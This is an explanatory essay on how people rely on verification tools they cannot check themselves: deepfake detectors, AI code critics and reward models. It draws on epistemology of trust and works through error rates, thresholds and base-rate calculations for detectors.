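# When people cannot judge an output unaided: what makes tool-assisted verification trustworthy

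## What it means to check an output you cannot judge yourself

Delegated verification means accepting or rejecting an output based on a tool's result because one cannot judge the output oneself. The practice is old. Shopkeepers, for example, use ultraviolet lamps to check banknotes. Generative AI has made it much more common, since software now produces video, prose and code that recipients often cannot assess, and other software has taken over part of the checking. Research on the subject comes from media forensics, AI safety and the psychology of how people use automated advice.

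In October 2026, a clip on X showed a large ship vanishing under a wave that broke over its bow. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) used two commercial detectors, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, to check it. Both rated the video as probably AI-generated, and Hive listed ByteDance's video model Seedance2 as the likely source. The fact-checkers also found AI-labeled copies dating back to at least March, but they did not find out who made the clip.

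The *producer* is the person or system whose output needs checking, here an unknown person with a video generator. The *verifier* is the tool that checks the output, here a detector. The *verdict* is what the verifier returns, which may be a label, a probability or a written comment. The *person relying* on the verdict is the fact-checker, who still has to turn it into a decision. If the detector returns a probability of 0.8, for example, somebody has to choose the score at which the newsroom decides not to run the story.

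People delegate judgement to tools to different degrees. A month after the ship clip, the same site examined a video of a scarred veteran saluting at a parade. Five detectors rated it as very likely to contain AI-generated content, but Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) also pointed to errors that any reader can check, such as drumsticks that disappeared and medals that merged into the uniform. For the ship clip, the main evidence was the detectors' scores and the older labelled copies, which a viewer cannot find by looking at the clip.

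A verifier can pass something bad, which is a *false accept*, or fail something good, which is a *false reject*. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous because researchers use them in opposite ways. Detection papers usually count a fake as the positive, so a missed fake is a false negative, but *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false positive.

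False rejects tend to get noticed because the owner of the genuine item complains. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that a Google detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes a Georgian legal case against protesters in which a video was flagged as AI because it contained some blurring and a red circle, both standard edits. When a fake passes, there is no such complaint, so anecdotes probably understate how often false accepts happen.

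### Three cases

Tools for authenticating photographs, video and sound use different kinds of evidence. A detector scores a file from its content alone. A signature validator reads the file's provenance, which is a record of its origin and editing history, signed cryptographically by a camera or program. The validator checks that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but it cannot show whether the scene took place. A watermark reader looks for a hidden signal that some generators put into their output. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how such a signal exposed a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support in July 2026. The producer of a file is often anonymous and may be trying to deceive. An editor, a moderator or a court decides what to do with the file.

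The second case comes from *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot evaluate unaided. The producer is a language model, and the verifier is another language model that writes a critique describing specific flaws for the person who must judge the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model built at OpenAI that takes a question and an answer containing code, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In the experiments, contractors then edited the critiques, often deleting the model's comments and less often adding their own. Missing a real bug is a false accept in this setting, and reporting a bug that does not exist is a false reject.

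OpenAI's later code reviewer has more to work with. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it the whole code repository and the ability to run programs, where earlier tools had mostly received just the changed lines. The developer decides whether to act on a comment, and did so in 52.7% of cases. The team also wrote down what a comment is worth:

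P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The sum covers only the comments the reviewer makes, so it leaves out any bug the reviewer does not flag. Trębacz and colleagues knowingly accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool.

A *reward model*, the verifier in the third case, stands in for human judgement while an AI system is being trained. Contractors compare or rate several answers to the same prompt, and engineers train the reward model to predict those ratings. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model, which is the producer, so that its answers score higher. The reward model receives a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the most common design, the Bradley-Terry model described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,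 the number reflects how likely people are to have preferred the answer.

Most of these verdicts go straight to the algorithm without anyone looking at them. People decide beforehand which comparisons to collect, and later when to stop training and whether to release the result. Because the verdict is a score with no line between pass and fail, the two errors show up in comparisons. A reward model that ranks a wrong answer above a right one makes a false accept and a false reject at once. The preferred balance between the errors also changes. According to Trębacz and colleagues, checks used in training can be over-sensitive because a false alarm there doesn't waste anyone's time, and they advise against using one verifier for both jobs.

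### How well people judge without help

People would not need tool-assisted verification if they could judge the outputs themselves. Good measurements of this ability exist for faces and video. In a University of Florida study, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half made by an image generator. The students were right 49% of the time. They recognised 67% of the real faces but also took 69% of the fake ones for real, so their answers carried almost no information about which was which. The better of two detectors scored 97% and did equally well on real and fake faces.

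On video, the order reversed and people did better than the detectors. A second group of 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes, and classified 63% correctly. They recognised 75% of the genuine clips and caught 50% of the fakes. The better detector was right on 49% of the clips. It caught 83% of the fakes but also labelled 86% of the genuine ones as fake. Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggested a reason in the University of Florida's February 2026 summary of the study, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*: "the videos have more cues, it's a richer context."

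That may be so, but the study cannot separate the effect of motion from the effect of detector choice. For images, the researchers picked detectors that had already worked well on the type of generator used to make the faces. For video, they excluded any detector trained on the collection that supplied the clips, which keeps the test fair but makes it harder for the detectors. Both sets of fakes were made with technology from about 2020.

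*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) gives firmer support for the human lead on video because it tested more detectors, comparing 95 of them with 200 people. Detectors had failed on deepfakes the team made earlier, perhaps because the camera moved and the face was small and partly out of view. The team therefore built CharadesDF, which contains 500 videos that volunteers shot at home of everyday activities such as drinking coffee, plus 500 face-swapped versions. On these videos, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%. On DF40, a standard collection of tidier YouTube footage, people averaged 74.3% and detectors 61.0%.

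A newsroom would not use an average of 95 detectors. On DF40 the detectors varied so much that a well-chosen one would have matched the typical viewer. On the home videos nearly all of them performed close to their poor average, so choosing well would hardly have helped. The errors ran in the same direction as in the Florida result. When the pooled human judgement was confidently wrong, the clip was usually a fake judged to be genuine. In the few cases where the pooled detectors were confidently wrong, they had classified a genuine clip as fake.

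The human advantage looks much weaker on newer fakes. Face-swapping alters part of a real recording, whereas current generators make the whole scene. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed short silent clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 74.5% of the fakes in an older face-manipulation collection but only 52.6% of the fully generated ones, on which many detectors were also close to chance. Their accuracy on genuine clips stayed at about 76%. In an earlier test with 87 viewers, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that people identified 43% of clips generated from a text prompt and mistook about half of the genuine nature footage for AI. Cloned voices also fool people. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners took them for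 the real speaker in 80% of cases.

### Perception, expertise and time

People fail at these tasks for different reasons, and the reason affects what can be done about it. Sometimes the evidence is in the file but people cannot perceive it. One generator in the DF26 test, LTX 2.3, animated the opening frame of a real video. Viewers called 25.2% of its clips and 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so in effect they could not tell the two apart. Three detectors still separated those clips from real ones fairly well. Shykula and colleagues conclude that the detectors use traces that people cannot see. Being careful does not obviously make up for this. In the Florida experiment with still faces, neither analytical thinking nor internet skill predicted who did better, though both helped slightly with video.

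Readers of program code can see every character but lack the expertise to judge it. The contractors who worked with McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent about fifty minutes on each answer. They still found far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did, partly because they did not know the software libraries involved. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. A different reviewer might have caught these errors, but a different reviewer would not have helped with the LTX clips.

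McAleese and colleagues give more weight to a more ordinary cause than missing knowledge, which is that contractors working alone made fewer comments. People run out of time and attention even on easy material. In an early experiment on critiques, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators read summaries that people understand quite well and can assess in about ten minutes. Without help, they spotted a planted flaw 27% of the time.

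Volume can make it impossible for people to check every output. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. At the contractors' pace of fifty minutes each, reading them would take about 83,000 hours a day, or more than ten thousand people working full time. News has a milder version of the problem, which Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* attributes to cost, because content has become cheap to make but is still slow and expensive to check. Reward models are the extreme case, because training needs a score for every answer the producer tries.

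Someone who lacks only time can judge a random sample of items carefully and compare those judgments with the verifier's. Someone who lacks expertise needs to hire an expert to do the same check. When a person cannot perceive the relevant difference, examining the sample more closely does not help, and the right answer has to come from another source. For the ship video, it came partly from older copies that carried an AI label.

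### Whether to trust, and how much

Whether a verifier is trustworthy is a separate question from whether a person trusts it to the right degree. Its trustworthiness depends on how often it errs, which kinds of items it gets wrong, and whether the producer can fool it. But an editor may ignore an excellent detector after one embarrassing false rejection, or believe a poor one because it shows a percentage.

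In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's work with an AI fact-checking assistant, Bridgers (2024) explained how an average can hide the second problem. Raters with the assistant may do better overall than raters without it. But separating the cases by whether the assistant was right can show that raters do worse than they would have alone when it is wrong, and that they still reject some of its correct verdicts.

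It is often right to trust a tool only partly. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* tested a range of detectors and found that they can help confirm a suspicion, but that other evidence should back up any conclusion. An editor who follows that advice treats a high score as a reason to look for the original upload. A newsroom can measure its detector's accuracy by running it on clips of known origin. To find out whether its editors trust the detector appropriately, the newsroom would also need a record of what they did with the scores, especially for clips the detector got wrong.

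## When trust in a verifier is justified

Suppose a picture editor runs a photograph through a detector, gets the label "AI-generated" and drops the picture, although she can see nothing wrong with it. A defence of her decision would have four steps:

1. The detector is reliable on photographs of this kind.
2. She has some reason to think so, and the reason does not come from the detector.
3. Nothing suggests that this photograph is an exception.
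4. So she is justified in accepting the verdict.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that the photograph is fake, because even a very good detector sometimes errs, and then she would be justified but wrong. Philosophers argued over all three premises long before deepfakes existed, mostly through thought experiments about clocks and clairvoyants, and much of that work also applies to software.

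### Right by luck

Someone who glances at a clock that stopped at three, and happens to do so at three o'clock, forms a true belief by a sensible habit, but the clock would have shown three whatever the time was. Philosophers usually credit this example to Bertrand Russell, and most agree that the person does not know the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) quotes Peter Unger's 1968 proposal that someone knows a thing only if it is "not at all accidental" that they are right about it.

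A detector can look useful even if it gives almost the same answer whatever it is shown. The better detector in the University of Florida's video test labelled most clips as fake, including genuine ones. A newsroom that tested it only on known fakes would have found it right five times out of six, even though its labels did not help distinguish fakes from genuine clips.

In 1979, Alvin Goldman turned the point about luck into a general theory called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The theory is vague about what share must be true, though it has to be well above half. Most versions count only processes inside the believer's head, which would exclude the detector. Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that this is too narrow. If an informant's eyesight falls just short of what justification requires, the listener's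 belief is not justified either, even though the listener did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the editor's justification depends partly on the detector. If last night's software update broke it, she may follow her usual careful procedure and still have an unjustified belief. A reliabilist could add that she was blameless, as some philosophers say of people whom an evil demon deceives through their senses.

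### Reliable without any reason to think so

In a story by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who knows nothing about it. The device makes him think about the temperature and accept what he thinks. He comes to believe, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature. Laurence BonJour's character Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified even though Norman's power is reliable.

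If these verdicts are right, a verifier's reliability is not enough to justify trusting it, and the person also needs some reason to believe it is reliable. BonJour makes the same objection more abstractly, and *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* reports and disputes it. Applied to the editor, the objection is that "If the detector is reliable, I have good reason to believe it" gives her no reason to believe the detector until she has grounds for thinking it is reliable.

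Goldman shares the intuition about both men but tries to explain it away. He suggests that people keep a mental list of ways of forming beliefs that have proved reliable, such as sight and memory, and another of ways that have not, such as wishful thinking. People withhold approval from clairvoyance because it resembles things on the bad list, and from an implanted thermometer because it matches nothing on the good one, even when the story stipulates perfect accuracy. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, objects that failing to match the good list should leave people with no clear reaction, whereas they react negatively to Truetemp. James Beebe argues in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* that the story leaves out so much that readers fill it in with mistaken assumptions. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) judges several such replies unsuccessful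 and proposes that the two men have a reason to doubt the source of their beliefs, which cancels whatever justification reliability gave them.

Nagel's own defence of reliabilism matters more for people who use tools. Truetemp first has a thought and then accepts it through a separate process. Accepting odd thoughts without being able to give a reason is an unreliable habit, even if these particular thoughts happen to be accurate. An internalist, who holds that justification depends on what believers can tell from their own point of view, may answer that the implant makes Truetemp accept only temperature thoughts, so the device and the habit together are reliable. Nagel allows that the story can be read this way, with some effort, but argues that intuitions about it are then a poor guide, because people find it hard to judge beliefs formed without self-conscious thought.

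The editor decides what to do with her detector's label, unlike Truetemp, whose beliefs come from a surgically implanted device. A reliabilist should therefore also assess how she chooses which tools to trust. If she would have accepted a label from whichever detector came up first in a search, her method is poor, because many detectors do little better than guessing on some material, as Postiglione and colleagues found with home videos. So reliabilists and internalists can both expect her to have some reason to trust the one she uses. In *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, Sankey faults Truetemp for a lack of curiosity and conscientiousness but excuses him because the surgery caused it, an excuse that doesn't apply to the editor.

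UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* explain how Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can reconcile the two views. Animal knowledge needs only a reliable connection to the truth, while reflective knowledge also needs a perspective on that connection. Truetemp could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. A training algorithm that uses a reward model's scores is at best in Truetemp's position, while the engineers who decided to train on those scores are in the editor's.

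The reason to trust a verifier also has to come from outside the verifier. In a 2000 example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. But she never checked the tank itself, and no reading could have counted against the gauge, so she has learned nothing about its reliability. A newsroom makes the same mistake if it judges a detector by the number of fakes found, when the only evidence that they were fakes is the detector's own label.

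People cannot demand independent reasons to trust every source of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James van Cleve's argument that this seems to lead to wide-ranging scepticism. For instance, people cannot check their senses without using them. The demand is easier to meet for a detector, because people have other ways to find out where a photograph came from.

### Exceptions, and exceptions to what

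Alice looks at a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her eyes worked reliably, but she should no longer be confident. Philosophers call the friend's remark a *defeater*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters within a person's perspective, such as experiences and beliefs, from facts outside it that prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. The red circle in the Georgian protest video was easy to see, so someone who knew that detectors can react to ordinary edits would have had the first kind of defeater for the detector's result.

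Goldman's early proposal about defeat covers what the editor could have found out as well as what she has noticed. Roughly, her belief is unjustified if she had another reliable method available that would have changed her mind. If an image search would have turned up the photographer's original, the fact that she never searched is no excuse. Critics have found counterexamples to the exact wording, but the third premise still needs something like it, because an editor who never checks won't find any reason for suspicion.

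A case can be an exception only to some rule, and reliabilism has a much-discussed difficulty in identifying the rule, known as the *generality problem*. Suppose Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. He formed this belief through perception, more specifically through vision, and more specifically still through seeing a maple tree in sunlight. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman ask which rate determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

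Whether a detector counts as reliable can depend on the class of items used to measure its success rate. The class might be all video, YouTube footage of faces, or clips that people shot at home. The detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested did worse on the home clips than on the YouTube footage. A broad class like "video" hides such failures, while a class as narrow as "this clip" contains one item, on which the detector is simply right or wrong. Beebe's solution amounts to splitting the class until further splits no longer change the success rate. Critics reply that the splitting may continue down to a single item, so that "reliable" just means "right". Jack Lyons would define the class by conditions that affect the process in a law-like way, as lighting affects sight. For a detector, these might include compression and the size of the face.

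Goldman thinks people can often judge a method reliable without being able to describe it. For example, Henry can call his friend Geraldine's basketball technique reliable after watching her sink more than 80% of her shots. That seems right as long as Geraldine keeps shooting under similar conditions. But Matthew Frise has pointed out that reliability varies over time, giving the example of weather forecasts, which are better now than they were twenty years ago. Fakes change, so a detector's good record can go out of date, and a detector that nobody updates will probably get worse.

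The editor can follow Beebe's advice only as far as the test results allow. She can start with the narrowest class of photographs on which someone has tested the detector, then look for ways her photograph differs from that class. A difference known to affect detectors, such as heavy compression, defeats her justification for trusting the result until someone has tested the detector on photographs with that difference.

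### Evidence at second hand

The editor's outside reason will usually rest on other people's work. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that most knowledge does too. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig holds that B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could never understand A's evidence. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. If such papers contain knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the community as a whole.

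Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections but should let the expert judge them. The main exception is that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

More controversially, Hardwig says that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because the case for it gets no stronger when B finds out about A. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that thesis but accepts that experts depend on one another. Detectors seem to support Almassi, because if a detector labels fakes "AI-generated" more often than it does genuine photographs, the label is ordinary evidence that an image is fake.

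Hardwig's account does not fully fit tools. He says that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and with a detector there may be no such person. Its makers know how it scored on test images, but they may be unable to explain why it labeled this photograph as it did. In that case, the chain ends with a record of the detector's performance. A critique that quotes a faulty line of code fits Hardwig's account better, because a competent programmer can follow the reason it gives.

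He also assumes that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. In the Florida study this held for still faces but not for video, where the students did better than either detector. So before deferring to a tool, people need to know how well they would do without it.

### What a novice can find out about a tool

Hardwig described the layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that novices who lack an expert's reasons may have reasons of their own for thinking that the expert's are good. His question was how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five sources of evidence:

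- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

The editor faces Goldman's question whenever two detectors return opposite labels.

Judging a verifier by its track record works best when the verifier is a tool. Goldman points out that people ignorant of a subject can still check some of an expert's past answers, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. People who cannot repair an air conditioner can likewise see that it works again. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot go out and gather an expert witness's record. A tool's record is easier to gather, since a newsroom can run a detector on hundreds of photographs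 whose origins it knows. Faulty code often crashes eventually, but the origin of an anonymous clip may never be known, so a detector's mistake about it may go unnoticed.

Third-party appraisals also apply to software verifiers, though they cover less than they do for human experts. A medical degree certifies a person who can apply what they know to new cases, while a benchmark score covers one version of a program on one collection of items. The maker may soon replace that version, as Google did after Full Fact questioned its detector's results.

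The people who build and sell a detector have interests, even though the detector itself does not. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to prefer independent tests to a vendor's own accuracy figures. A tool can also be biased unintentionally, as the Florida video detector was towards "fake", but repeated testing will expose bias more easily in a tool than in a person.

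Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. The second detector adds evidence only if it would sometimes avoid the first one's mistakes, and detectors trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

Many detectors and reward models return only a number, but a critique gives reasons, and Goldman thinks a novice can use them directly or indirectly. A reader who can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion has direct justification, and hardly needs to trust the critic. Otherwise, the reader may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and infer indirectly that the first knows more. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Readers of AI critiques have more reason to be careful, since a language model can describe a nonexistent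 bug as fluently as a real one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements in such disputes, and Goldman himself called his results mixed. The prospects for tools are somewhat better, mainly because people can test them repeatedly.

### Software that nobody can follow step by step

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted reliabilism to computers, with scientific simulations in mind. A process is *epistemically opaque* to people who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. Most simulations are opaque to everyone because they have more steps than a person could check. Under *computational reliabilism*, researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

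Goldman's theory does not require people to show that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek say that researchers who use a testing procedure to justify trusting a simulation must give reasons for trusting the procedure. They describe four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether models with different structures give the same result. The other two are the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

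The theory fits detectors only partly. Engineers can verify that a detector's code runs as designed, but no equation defines a fake photograph for them to check the code against, so trust has to rest mainly on validation and past performance. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which summarises the theory as it applies to deep neural networks, also lists the social processes through which communities come to accept a system. Acceptance seems a weak indicator, since a community can accept a bad tool. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) is more helpful on which class of cases to choose, because it defines reliability over the kinds of cases in which people use the system for a given task.

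Critics of the approach would rather examine how the tool works. Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that people can understand well-built programs part by part. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides details on purpose. Newman's remedy looks even less promising for a detector that learned from examples, since no programmer wrote down the rules it applies. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán contrasts his own position with the view that justification comes from access to an algorithm's inner workings. Such access has some value, because it might reveal that a detector reacts to red circles, which a test without red circles would miss.

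The theory also faces a regress. A simulation's reliability depends on its random number generator, for example, so somebody has to vouch for the generator too, and then for the method they used to check it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. For a detector, the chain can at least reach something that does not depend on detectors, such as photographs the testers took themselves.

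### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, and use "trust" only for relations in which betrayal is possible. Someone who relies on a shelf may be annoyed when it collapses, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Likewise, people can rely on a detector but cannot trust it in this sense.

Sosa has argued that the difference matters little for knowledge, because instruments and testimony both justify beliefs through their reliability. One objection is that a witness who vouches for something takes responsibility for it, and the listener can hold the witness to it, whereas nobody can sensibly treat an instrument this way. If that gives the listener an extra reason to believe, then testimony does not justify beliefs through reliability alone. In Sosa's favour, sincerity does little to justify a belief without reliability. Goldman imagines a driver resting with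 his eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing cars. When the driver opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold, he no longer has any justification for believing the descriptions, however honest the man may be.

AI-written critiques are the hardest to classify because they read like testimony. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Taken literally, that might cover a critique by a language model. Goldman tentatively suggests another basis for believing what people say, which is that children learn early on that speakers usually talk about things they can see. That experience is with human speakers, so it doesn't support trusting a language model's comments on code. It is safer to treat the critique as an instrument reading and ask how often the model's past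 critiques were right.

The four-step argument requires only reliance, because it doesn't assume that the detector means well. The fuller kind of trust is still relevant, but it applies to the detector's makers, who may or may not report their tests honestly and warn users about faults. Hardwig's personal grounds for refusing to defer also apply to the makers.

Research on AI often uses "trust" more loosely, and a useful distinction there is between warranted and unwarranted trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing how trustworthy the model is could change how much the person trusts it. Trust in a trustworthy model can therefore be unwarranted, in which case it is only by luck that nothing goes wrong. Similarly, distrust is warranted when the model's shortcomings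 cause it.

Suppose two editors follow the labels of a highly accurate detector, one because it did well in independent tests and the other because it displays a percentage. They will make the same decisions as long as the detector stays accurate. If the newsroom replaced it with a less accurate one and circulated the new test results, the first editor would start to doubt the labels, while the second would keep following them.

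## Error rates, base rates and detectors of synthetic media

An independent test can give an editor good reason to rely on a detector, but she usually sees the result as a single figure, such as "95% accurate". That figure combines two error rates, one for fakes and one for genuine items. It also leaves out how common fakes are in the material she checks, which she needs to work out how often a "fake" label will be right.

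### From a score to a verdict

Engineers build a detector by training a classifier to distinguish images, clips or recordings known to be genuine from those known to be fake. The classifier may learn any difference that helps, including accidental ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work on test collections where traces of file compression, rather than signs of synthesis, produced the high accuracy.

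The classifier returns a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score usually means the item is more likely fake. Many video detectors score single frames, so Shykula and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 frames from each clip. Many tools set the default threshold for a "fake" verdict at 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false rejects but lets more fakes through.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, or AUROC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, with ties counting half:

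AUC = P(fake scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

Guessing gives an AUC of 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't determine the error rates at any particular threshold. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which every fake scores 0.9 and every genuine item scores 0.8. The AUC is 100%, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every item as fake. A threshold of 0.85 would make no mistakes, but people need items already known to be fake or genuine to find it.

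In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined a speech detector. Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. Finding that threshold requires the right answers for the test set. The detector's equal error rate was 0.21% on the collection it came from and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, which has more realistic recordings. When Zhou and Wang kept the threshold from the first collection, as a user would have to, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. Genuine recordings still mostly scored better than fakes, so the equal error rate stayed fairly low, but most of them fell on the wrong side of the original threshold.

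Zhou and Wang also tried seven ways of correcting the detector without labelled data. The one that worked best on In-the-Wild treated the recordings with the top quarter of scores as genuine and those with the bottom quarter as fake, then moved the threshold to fit those labels. It cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On another collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same correction made the detector accept every recording as genuine. So even setting the threshold can depend on knowing roughly how common fakes are.

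*Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video, though it tested only one detector. On unfamiliar data, the detector still partly ranked fakes above real videos, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 collapsed. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested five speech detectors with thresholds fixed beforehand. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are right. On the In-the-Wild dataset, F1 fell from 91.35% with a threshold chosen using the test answers to as low as 64.65% with a preset one, so a better threshold would have recovered much of the loss. A better threshold would have helped little on SocialDF, a collection of social media recordings, where F1 was 50.89% with a preset threshold and only 52.92% with one chosen using the test answers.

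### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of fakes and on 95% of genuine items, and a platform runs it on 10,000 uploads, of which 1 in 100 is fake. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine uploads, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 "fake" verdicts are right, or 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(fake, given a "fake" verdict) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

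If half the uploads are fake, the same detector correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250, so 95% of the uploads it flags are fake.

The calculation is easier to reuse with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a "fake" verdict is the share of fakes that get it divided by the share of genuine items that get it, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Odds of 1 to 99 that an item is fake become 19 to 99, a probability of 16%, and even odds become 19 to 1, or 95%. The ratio measures the strength of the detector's evidence, but the user has to supply the starting odds. A fact-checker who tests only clips that already look suspicious might start near even odds, while a platform scanning every upload may start far lower. The same tool could therefore be useful to the fact-checker but very harmful if the platform used it to delete posts automatically.

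When 1 upload in 100 is fake, the detector needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 for 95% of the platform's "fake" verdicts to be right. If it still caught 95% of fakes, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 genuine upload in 2,000. The AUC covers all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance at one this strict. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) found that leading detectors performed much worse at strict thresholds.

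Plain accuracy is also misleading because it depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 models on 79 fake and 21 genuine images, chosen to be difficult. A rule that labels every image fake scores 79% on this set, although its verdicts have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and so provide no evidence about whether an image is fake. The team therefore ranked the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives such a rule a score of zero. Some models that ranked images well by how likely they were to be fake still classified them poorly at the default threshold.

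Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six free tools of the kind an editor might find online. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests without knowing which images were fake. Three tools are classifiers that return a verdict, and the other three display patterns of noise and compression that the investigators had to interpret. The table converts the results into likelihood ratios and shows how often a "fake" verdict would be right at two base rates.

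| Tool | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Likelihood ratio | Right if 1 in 100 is fake | Right if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 63 of 90 | 5 of 60 | 8.4 | 8% | 89% |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 43 of 90 | 4 of 60 | 7.2 | 7% | 88% |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 47 of 90 | 5 of 60 | 6.3 | 6% | 86% |
| Forensically (interpreted) | 52 of 63 | 11 of 37 | 2.8 | 3% | 74% |
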